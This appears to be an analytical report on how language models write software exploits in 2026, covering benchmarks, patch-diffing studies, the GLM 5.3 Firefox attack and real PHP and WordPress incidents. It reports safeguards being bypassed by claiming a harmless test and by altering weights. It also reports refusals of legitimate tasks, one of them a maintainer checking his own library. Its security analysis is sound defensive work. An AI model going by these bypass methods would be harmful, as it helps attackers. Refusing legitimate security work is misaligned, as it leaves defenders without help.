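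The surviving exploits mostly used known ways around the mitigations. The researchers list several, and cite earlier exploits or published explanations for most of them. Using these methods still takes skill, because the agent must recognise which one suits a particular flaw and adapt it. These exploits are closer to those in Heelan's QuickJS experiment, where agents used known gaps in mitigations, than to the unusual exploit for CVE-2023-6702.

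The effect varied by target. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits but only 25 of 107 for ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27 in V8 but 8 of 22 in the kernel, where Mythos Preview kept 3 of 12. These numbers are small, but they give reason not to rank either the targets or the models on a single scale.

### Why the rankings differ

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved three quarters as many tasks as Mythos Preview overall, and nearly twice as many kernel tasks. The V8 sandbox explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks' results. ExploitBench always has the sandbox on, and GPT-5.5 usually failed to get past it. ExploitGym's main scores come from runs with the sandbox off, and most of its tasks don't involve V8.

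The scoring also affects the weaker models. Opus 4.7 built primitives on 12 of ExploitBench's flaws, about as many as GPT-5.5, and received credit for each. ExploitGym gives no credit for primitives. Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks there, fewer than its predecessor Opus 4.6. It often stopped after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited, and on average it used only 14 of its 120 minutes. A low ExploitGym score can therefore reflect a lack of persistence as well as a lack of skill. GPT-5.4 also refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

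The best models exploited about the same share of flaws in V8 as in ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview exploited 21% in each group, and GPT-5.5 exploited 14% in ordinary programs and 15% in V8. The comparison depends on which flaws the researchers happened to collect, and V8 ran with its sandbox off. The kernel was clearly harder for Mythos Preview, which exploited 6% of the flaws there, but only slightly harder for GPT-5.5, which exploited 11%.

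Kernel exploits are likely to be difficult to write because all running programs share the kernel's heap, so activity elsewhere disturbs the layout that an attacker is trying to arrange. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. These difficulties make GPT-5.5's 22 kernel successes among the more convincing signs of depth in the study, although only eight remained with mitigations on.

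On V8 with mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplied the patch and allowed three attempts, while ExploitGym withheld the patch and allowed one. According to Cheng and colleagues, ExploitBench took its flaws from a list of V8 exploits, whereas many of ExploitGym's came from automatic crash reports, and agents did worse on those than on flaws that people had reported. Mythos Preview needed slightly over two hours on average to escape the sandbox in ExploitBench, so ExploitGym's time limit would have ended many of those attempts before they succeeded.

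Neither percentage measures how often real attacks succeed. Someone attacking a browser has the advantage of being able to choose the most promising of many flaws and retry for weeks. But they also face obstacles that these tests leave out, including uncertain software versions, a second sandbox and defenders who may notice a crash.

### Money in smart contracts

Cheng and colleagues also report results on SCONE-bench, a test that Anthropic developed with MATS, a research training programme. Its targets are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. The agent must find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that takes its money in a simulation.

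The 2026 version uses 12 contracts that real attackers exploited after January 1, the newest model's training cutoff. Agents receive no description of the flaw, unlike those in the other two benchmarks. Mythos Preview exploited each of the 12 within eight attempts and took a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model. It was the only model to exploit the makina contract, and only it and Opus 4.7 exploited truebit.

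This is good evidence that it can find and exploit a flaw in one continuous effort. But the flaws are in the contracts' rules, so the agent doesn't need to arrange memory or get past address randomisation. The dollar total also depends heavily on the few contracts that held the most money. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the total for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, which is impossible for a fixed set of contracts that one model has already solved completely, so the trend is a poor guide to how quickly exploit-writing skill is growing.

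### Later models

The May results no longer show how well the best models perform. By June 2026, the website LLM Stats listed Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, at 78% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview had scored 68%, or 69% with reminders. Anthropic reported the new score itself, and LLM Stats marks it as unverified.

LLM Stats describes the percentage as the share of challenges in which the model captures the target, but according to Epoch AI, the benchmark's official leaderboard uses the average share of the 16 abilities that a model reaches. If Anthropic used the leaderboard's measure, Fable 5 reached about 12.5 abilities per flaw and Mythos Preview about 11. That would be a clear improvement, but it wouldn't show how many of the 41 flaws Fable 5 could fully exploit.

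Higher scores on these flaws may also become less informative over time. Lee and Brumley released the test environments publicly, recommend the same design for both training and testing models, and have held none of the flaws back from training. A later model could therefore have trained on the flaws used to test it, and new flaws would be needed to check whether its skill had improved.

The Chinese models in the May test were still far behind. GLM 5.1 built a primitive inside the sandbox on three flaws, Kimi K2.6 needed reminders to do so on three, and neither escaped it. Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months of their May article, sharply reducing the expertise needed to write such exploits.

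## Security patches turned into exploits, June to October 2026

ExploitBench gave its agents the patch for each flaw, and attackers get the same help whenever a software maker publishes a security fix. The changed lines are usually close to the mistake. If a fix to iwconfig added a check on the length of the interface name, a reader could guess that older versions accept names that are too long. Comparing the old and new versions, called patch diffing, lets an attacker skip most of the search for a flaw and start on the exploit.

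This is easiest with open-source programs, because anyone can read the changes as the programmers wrote them. For closed software such as Windows, the attacker has only the compiled program and must first use a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code without most of the original names. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that, according to Google, attackers find AI more useful for N-days than for zero-days because the model has two versions and some release notes to read instead of a whole program to search. Google has also found a criminal tool that works this way.

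Patch diffing used to be slow enough to protect people who updated within a few weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. These calendar times include days when nobody was working on an exploit, so they overstate the work involved. But RAND's median of 22 days for developing an exploit suggests that a specialist often needed weeks.

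### Eighteen Firefox patches and 21 Windows patches

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much language models shorten this time. For Firefox, they chose 18 JavaScript engine fixes that Mozilla had shipped in February and March 2026. For each fix, the model received the changed code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and test builds of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers removed the developers' tests, which could have shown how to trigger the flaws.

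Each model had three attempts per flaw, and an input counted only if it crashed the old build and not the new one. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11, and the older Opus 4.5 triggered two. In another test with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The models then tried to turn their crashes into exploits that could read a secret file JavaScript could not normally access. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight flaws, Opus 4.8 with two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with one each. This is better evidence of breadth than Anthropic's April test on Firefox, where nearly all the exploits used the same two bugs. But the target was again the engine's stand-alone shell, without the browser's sandbox.

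Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and its eighth in about 12 hours. These are best-case times. For each flaw, the researchers added the fastest of three crash attempts to the fastest of three exploit attempts, and they timed the flaws as if separate copies of the model were working on all of them at once. Much slower times would still have fitted within the patch gap, because the median fix in the set was public for 19 days before Mozilla released it. Many other products leave attackers more time because, unlike Firefox, they don't update themselves.

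The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each lets someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges. The model had no source code. For each flaw, it worked from the compiled program before and after the patch, a decompiled copy of the unpatched version, a comparison of the two versions' functions and Microsoft's short public notice.

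Several models could trigger most of these flaws. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed the kernel with 13 of them, Opus 4.8 with 15 and Mythos Preview with 18. Only Mythos Preview gained full control of the computer, which it did with eight flaws at a total cost of $15,700. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts, building primitives for reading and writing memory and finding where the kernel was loaded, but it never combined these into a working exploit.

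These eight exploits are the study's best evidence of depth, because the model had to read decompiled code and get past the kernel's mitigations. The researchers checked each exploit by rebuilding it and running it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine. But they apparently let exploits depend on settings an administrator can legitimately change, so some might fail on a computer with the default settings.

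Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the eight took about 5.7 hours. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update-management service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14, though a crash doesn't prove a rating wrong. It also gained full control through one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest that ratings based on what human researchers can do may need to change.

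### Who supplied the expertise

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". Their figures are less dramatic. The Windows flaws came from two months of patches and yielded eight exploits, an average of four a month at a monthly cost of nearly $8,000. No exploits came from the other 13 flaws.

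The claim about expertise goes beyond what the study tested. No beginner took part, and specialists chose the flaws and told the model which change fixed each one. For Windows, they also prepared the decompiled code and the comparison, and set up a test machine with the exact vulnerable version, configured to crash as soon as the model triggered a memory flaw. Scripts compiled the model's code, copied it to that machine, ran it and reported how the kernel had crashed. A beginner would have to know that all this was needed and then get it working.

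But much of this preparation is reusable. The decompiler, Ghidra, is free, and preparing the Windows files took about two hours of computing. Once someone packages the setup, the next user may need to know very little, because the model worked without human help during the attempts. The study is good evidence that a model can replace the specialist who writes the exploit, but it doesn't show that someone without training could have run the whole process. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that a real attacker must find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

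An experienced person working with a model can be much faster than these autonomous runs. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst with more than ten years' experience, used a model to build an exploit in half an hour from fixes to React, a widely used web framework. Experienced reverse engineers used to need days. Anand already knew what a working exploit required, so his time is a poor guide to how a beginner would do.

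### Six Firefox releases and an open-weight model

Epoch AI tried to reproduce an unskilled attacker's situation more closely, and attacked the complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

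Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users. It describes them there as ordinary improvements and normally keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months after the release. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that researchers gave GLM 5.3 a Firefox version, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version and then gave it no more help. The model therefore had to pick the security fixes out of the routine changes and decide which flaws to attack, whereas Xiao and colleagues had done both for their models in advance.

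The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The versions were each current for an average of a little under a week, so an attacker who started on release day would typically have had roughly five days or more to use the exploit before the next version came out.

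In one attempt, GLM 5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and built a way to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections, including the sandbox, still blocked access to the file. The model diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added more stages until the page could read the file.

Stealing a file is a smaller achievement than running the attacker's own code on the visitor's computer, but Epoch AI did not make running code the goal. File theft could still do serious harm, because a browser's files can include saved passwords and the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

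### The unpublished second flaw

GLM 5.3 did not reach the file using public fixes alone. Ament and colleagues write that every attack on the most recent Firefox versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate zero-day, which got past the browser's normal protections. Because the zero-day was unpublished, the model had to find it without a patch as a guide.

The task was harder if the model had to find the flaw again each time, because being given it from an earlier run would have removed one of the most difficult stages. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the model rediscovered the flaw in every case and used it to escape the sandbox. This account is second-hand, and Ament and colleagues don't address the point in their summary. They do state that the attacks used only information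 available when each version came out, which would rule out giving the model a flaw that nobody had published.

Even if GLM 5.3 found the flaw from scratch each time, the six successes are not fully independent. Epoch AI refers to a single unpublished flaw, and successive versions of Firefox share most of their code, so some of the patch-gap flaws may have been the same too. The result is good evidence that GLM 5.3 could repeatedly find and use one way out of the sandbox, but not that it could find others. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in future.

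The preparation cost far more than the attacks. Six successes at $1,000 each come to about $6,000 of the more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on model use for the Firefox work. The rest included preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. Ament and colleagues say their setup imitates an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker could not have paid for that development. A real attacker could avoid some of the expense, because they would attack the current version and wouldn't need to reconstruct what was public on an earlier date. But they might need several tries, and the summary gives no success rate per attempt.

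Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on those as well. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, as a candidate.

The failure may have come more from a lack of suitable flaws than from an inability to exploit them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws. The model chained them into an exploit with eight hours of its own work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Against an up-to-date Chrome, GLM 5.3 had to find a usable combination itself, in a browser whose developers had been fixing flaws at a record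 pace. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the earlier studies in which agents did much better when told what the flaw was.

### When a rumour is enough

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, to move fixes from test versions to the main release faster, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain those flaws. An incident in August suggests that keeping a fix private may not be enough if others learn that it exists.

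Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, posted a fix for a path traversal flaw in an OCaml web library. This kind of flaw lets an attacker use a specially written web address to get files from outside the folder a server is supposed to publish. Willison (2026) quotes his report that within about ten minutes his own website was receiving requests that probed for such flaws. He inferred that automated watchers were following public code repositories.

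He also found that his own agents could have discovered the exploit before the fix was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Anthropic's Fable model refused the request, but the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description.

Exploiting a path traversal can take a single request and requires no manipulation of memory, so this is evidence of speed, not depth. Madhavapeddy also knew which library contained the flaw and that the flaw was real. The probes are harder to interpret, because automated scanners routinely try such addresses on public websites, and the timing of the probes may have been a coincidence. But models clearly need less help with simple flaws than they did in 2024, when GPT-4 usually failed on published web flaws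 unless it had the official description. In this case, a rough idea of the problem was enough.

This is a problem for embargoes, under which the few people who know about a flaw agree to stay silent until a fix is ready. The Decoder describes a five-day embargo that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had arranged with Linux distributors for a flaw named Dirty Frag. It lasted only hours because other people independently discovered and published the same class of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready when the details spread. The Decoder doesn't establish that those people used AI, so the case doesn't show how much models have weakened embargoes.

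### Comparing the studies

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to the two main studies. The rumour case is too informal to include.

| Question | Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Ament and colleagues, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the agent get? | Ran code in the engine's shell with 8 of 18 flaws | Full control from an ordinary account with 8 of 21 flaws | A web page read a visitor's file in 6 of 6 versions |
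| Were the mitigations on? | No browser sandbox | Kernel mitigations on | Complete browser with its normal protections |
| What did it know at the start? | Which code change fixed the flaw, and how severe the flaw was | Which functions had changed, and Microsoft's notice, but no source code | All public code changes, with the security fixes unmarked |
| Was the work original and reliable? | New exploits for known flaws; best of three attempts at each stage | New exploits for known flaws; best of three attempts | One unpublished flaw as well as known ones; no success rate per attempt |
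| What did people do? | Selected the patches and built the test environment | The same, and prepared the decompiled code and scripts | Built the environment at great expense and gave one initial instruction |

Epoch AI's browser test was more realistic than Anthropic's Firefox test. Its model began with less information, faced more protections, and had to find part of the attack itself. The exploits in Anthropic's Windows test went further, gaining complete control of the machine, but they assumed that the attacker already had an account on it. An attack that went from a web page to control of Windows would have to combine both kinds of work, which neither study tried.

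Both studies are weakest on reliability. The 50-attempt test measured only how consistently models could trigger a crash, and neither group reports how often a finished exploit works over repeated runs, which kernelCTF would require for its bonus. Both studies do provide solid evidence that models can now get through the stages after the crash. Project Zero's team spent most of its eleven weeks on the Pixel in those stages, but the targets differ too much to compare the times directly.

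### What an open-weight result adds

Before August, most of the evidence for expert-level exploit writing came from Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, or from public models with their safety filters off. Epoch AI's experiment involved no special access. Ament and colleagues described the task to GLM 5.3 as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused.

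*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk and chose temporary guardrails. Once the weights are public, however, the company can't withdraw them or cut off someone who misuses them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Kumari reports that the researchers also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, but Epoch AI's experience with refusals supports their findings.

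It is less clear how far GLM 5.3 was behind the best closed models. According to Kumari, Anthropic recorded complete exploits on ExploitBench in 50 of 410 attempts by GLM 5.3 and 56 of 410 by Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 did far better than GLM 5.1, which had not escaped V8's sandbox once in May. Mythos Preview's success rate was lower than Lee and Brumley's results imply, so the conditions probably differed, and the two new figures are best compared only with each other. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates from a combination of cyber tests that GLM 5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

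In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to twelve months. If the ExploitBench comparison is a fair guide, the first such model became widely available in about three months.

Open weights also make the evidence easier to check. Outsiders couldn't repeat Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, but anyone with enough computing power can run GLM 5.3 on the same older versions of Firefox, and Z.ai can't change or retire that copy. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders benefit from this access too. The closed model refused to help Madhavapeddy when he was checking a library he was trying to protect.

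## Exploits outside the laboratory, May to December 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, released an emergency update for two flaws in its core. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warned that an attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in. In August, researchers working with language models had written exploits for the flaws. They were working on software in real use rather than a target prepared for a test. People had known about the underlying weakness for years, but nobody had shown that an attacker could use it.

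### A weakness that nobody had exploited

Both flaws arise when PHP abandons a request partway through, typically because the request has reached its memory limit. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that PHP then jumps to its clean-up code. If PHP was still building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats it as complete. In the second flaw, a failed request leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already released, and a later request may use that memory.

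Making PHP run out of memory is easy, but taking over a server this way is much harder. The failure has to come when the unfinished data is useful, and the attacker has to influence what the leftover memory contains and know the exact version and build of PHP on the server.

The general idea was old. According to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), the finders' own account, Stefan Esser discovered a related flaw in PHP's memory limit in 2004 and thought it too serious to release his exploit. Two security companies then wrote their own private exploits. In 2020 a user reported that certain long variables could exhaust PHP's memory, but little came of it. The problem surfaced again in 2024, around the time of an outside security audit, and the developers left it unfixed because nobody had proved it was exploitable.

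*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language's development, also blamed disagreement among PHP's developers. The possible fixes risked breaking existing sites, making them easier to crash or forcing changes to outside extensions. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months because there was no known way to use the flaw to run code and few people understood the engine well enough.

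Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz made a stronger claim. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that he told WIRED the bug went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". The history doesn't support that. People exploited the related flaw by hand in 2004, and the accounts of the newer one don't mention any specialist trying for a long time and failing, as researchers did for a year with CVE-2024-0519 in Chrome. The exploit was clearly difficult, but few people may have tried to write it.

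### What the people and the models contributed

Calif began its audit on July 30 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives its models to people looking for flaws in open-source software. Calif's researchers didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already used AI to examine PHP extensively. But by August 1, after asking questions based on Esser's old findings, they had the components of an attack that could run code on a WordPress site. They kept looking for better variants and found two more, which led to reliable exploits for two common ways of running PHP.

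The table combines several accounts of who worked on the flaws.

| Group | Models | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Calif | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported the first flaw on August 11, sent a working exploit three days later and made a second report on August 21 |
| OpenAI | Its own | Reported the same root cause on August 11 and a further route of attack on September 18 |
| Wiz | Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own tool | Found its first flaw on August 19 and reported it on August 24 |
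| PHP's security team | Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Used AI to help check reports and reproduce exploits, while people assessed the reports and decided on the fixes |

Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who made the discovery, said that he had used no special models and no tools that others couldn't get. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) reports that he attributed his success to knowing the history of PHP's flaws. He told The Times, according to Fakti's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* (2026), that he was at first unsure whether the AI had made a mistake and had to check for himself.

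The earlier audits offer a rough test of how much his direction mattered. PHP's code had not changed much since those audits, which had not produced an exploit, so knowing where to look probably helped a lot. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July, so the earlier audits presumably used weaker models. OpenAI and Wiz also found the same root cause within four weeks of the start of Calif's audit, and @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) describes OpenAI's first report as independent. The new models probably made a difference too, because several teams succeeded in one month after two years in which none had.

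Wiz gives the models more credit than Austin does, saying they let one researcher finish in a week what would have taken a large team months. But Wiz offers no measured comparison, and it belongs to Google, whose Gemini model it singled out for praise. The tasks it describes are more informative than the estimate. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used AI to study the memory failures and refine the exploits, both of which belong to the slow stages after the crash, and to test patches.

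There is good evidence that the exploits work. PHP's developers had set the problem aside because they had no exploit for it, but on August 15 they confirmed that Calif's worked. PHP's advisory describes a demonstrated attack in which a single kind of request takes effect before any of the website's own code runs. Calif says it also took control of current versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without logging in. This is much harder than the web attacks of 2024, which mostly applied standard techniques to badly written sites. The exploit gives the attacker only PHP's permissions, though, so controlling the whole server would require another step.

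Decoy servers run by Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the critical PHP flaws that OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover four days before the flaws were announced, as Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports. Public rumours had begun only about two days before the announcement. Amazon doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws. Many companies and government agencies were already preparing for the fix, so a leak is as plausible as an independent discovery. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the possibility that the flaws would have stayed harmless without AI, which could be true only if nobody else was going to exploit them.

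### Why so few servers fell

Attackers got a head start on the update because Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit and the software supplier Chainguard released corrected packages before the official announcement. Anyone could then compare the corrected packages with the old ones. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions soon afterwards.

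Three weeks later, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Most involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administrators had left the management page open to the internet. Some security professionals concluded that the companies involved had exaggerated the danger.

*Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, by the security company Hacktron, offers another explanation, that the exploit has to be adapted to each target and this takes real skill. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in just under three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. The open-weight GLM 5.3 could run code on a local copy but hadn't broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours.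 Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the first stage, leaking information from the server's memory.

The models' order could be partly due to luck, since only one outcome was reported per model, on one target. But even with a complete exploit to start from, the strongest models needed hours of work. The test also tempers Epoch AI's result with GLM 5.3 on Firefox, because the open-weight model failed on another demanding program despite a much better starting point.

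The break-ins became more serious in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers had been using the flaws against Check Point's security gateways since October 30, installing backdoors and in some cases destructive tools. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government. Tom's Hardware describes what may be the same breach, in which attackers combined the PHP exploit with a Linux kernel flaw to gain full control of 25 servers that seemed to be linked to the US government. These cases show that skilled attackers can use the exploit on real systems. The reports don't mention language models, so they provide little evidence about whether a model had replaced the attackers' own skill.

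### A WordPress exploit for $25

In a similar case three months earlier, the model seems to have done more of the difficult work. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes a researcher at the company spending $25 on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and exploit a chain of flaws in WordPress. The chain allowed remote code execution (RCE), meaning that a stranger could run code on a standard WordPress site.

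The first flaw, in a feature that bundles several requests into one, led to an SQL injection. The researcher, Kues, found that part fairly easy to understand. The model then spent about four hours turning database access into code execution, and Kues needed much longer to work out what it had done. Searchlight Cyber calls this part of the exploit "completely absurd". Tenable (2026), another security company, quotes Kues's view that no researcher could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI.

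His claim is about speed, and a person might have built the exploit in several weeks. But it is hard to describe an exploit as routine work done faster when a professional struggles to follow it afterwards. The chain does not involve corrupted memory, so it does not show the same kind of depth as a browser exploit. It did require the model to see how several apparently harmless features of a large application could affect one another, which agents in the earlier web studies were particularly bad at.

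PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, suggests that the model got so far because an agent makes it easy to keep investigating what else a flaw allows. It says a person could reasonably have recorded the first flaw as a way around a permission check and moved on. If this explanation is right, part of what looks like insight is persistence. People can persist too, but they rarely do so on a lead that will probably come to nothing.

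Brokers pay $500,000 for such an exploit, a price that would probably not last if many people could produce one for $25. Two other companies, Calif and Hacktron, reproduced the full chain over the weekend after the fix came out. Attackers followed, and Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that they were installing lasting backdoors on servers that had not been updated.

Calif then built a second chain that went from running code in WordPress to controlling the server. Austin, writing as Ryan A. (2026) in *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, calls the chain "nothing fancy" and estimates that a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks to build it. Calif built it in under an hour with Codex.

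### Candidates, vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws

Developers and AI companies were searching for flaws on a far larger scale. In November, OpenAI announced that its new security model, ChatGPT Cyber, had found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel and 81 "novel" vulnerabilities in Firefox. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per potential issue. Individuals were also using OpenAI's models, including Max Justicz, who found a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu.

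OpenAI described the kernel results as potential issues, which somebody still has to confirm, and the Firefox results as vulnerabilities. Neither total is a count of exploits, and only some confirmed vulnerabilities can support a working exploit.

Earlier results allow a very rough estimate of how many of the 948 kernel issues are exploitable. Of the 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla in early 2026, 22 were vulnerabilities. At that rate, the kernel issues would include about 190 vulnerabilities. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws, it wrote working exploits for a little over 20. If the same share of the 190 were exploitable, there would be around 40 exploitable flaws. The programs, models and standards for a report all differed, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. Finding 40 new exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel for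 $1.2 million would still be a remarkable result, but the 948 figure is a badly misleading measure of the model's ability.

Maintainers have to sort the real flaws from the invalid reports. @IT reports that PHP's security team had published 15 CVE entries since July while dealing with over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A candidate that costs a company $1,270 to produce may take one of them days to assess, and a real flaw can take more than two months to repair, as the PHP flaws show.

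On November 19, after the October update, PHP fixed another 18 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Depthfirst, a security company, had found one of the critical flaws with models tuned for security work. All 18 require unusual settings or setups, which makes them less useful to attackers than the two October flaws. The increase extends well beyond PHP. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws published by large technology companies and open-source projects rose from a couple of dozen in a typical month a few years ago to about 600, according to Mother Jones. This is strong evidence of greater volume, but it doesn't show how many of the 600 a specialist would have struggled to find.

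### Attackers' use of models

In May, Google reported the first public case of a zero-day exploit that criminals appear to have developed with AI. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) describes a script that got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google said the criminals planned to use the script against many targets at once and that finding it may have stopped them. Google also told the tool's developers about the flaw.

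Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code. The script contained long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google said it did not believe the criminals had used its Gemini models.

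Even if a model did both jobs, bypassing a login check is one of the less demanding kinds of exploit. But finding an unknown flaw in popular software was more than agents could usually manage in 2024, so the case marks an advance in what criminals could do. The plan for mass use suggests greater volume more than expert depth. Google's report called AI tools "expert-level force multipliers", but this case is better evidence that the tools increase how much attackers can do than that they work at an expert level.

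In October, The Information reported that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America. They used models from Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI, according to Mother Jones. The 400 includes every institution targeted, whether or not the hackers broke in, and the account mentions no new vulnerability or unusually difficult exploit. The campaign is the clearest case of models increasing the volume of attacks, since a small group could not easily have attacked 400 institutions by hand.

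The attackers evaded some of the models' safeguards by telling the models that they were being tested in a harmless environment. Epoch AI's researchers had used a similar but true description to get GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox. Hacktron suggests that there have been no mass attacks on PHP partly because AI companies vet and monitor the users of their strongest models. The Latin American case shows that such controls can fail, although the attackers may have been using models that the companies considered less dangerous.

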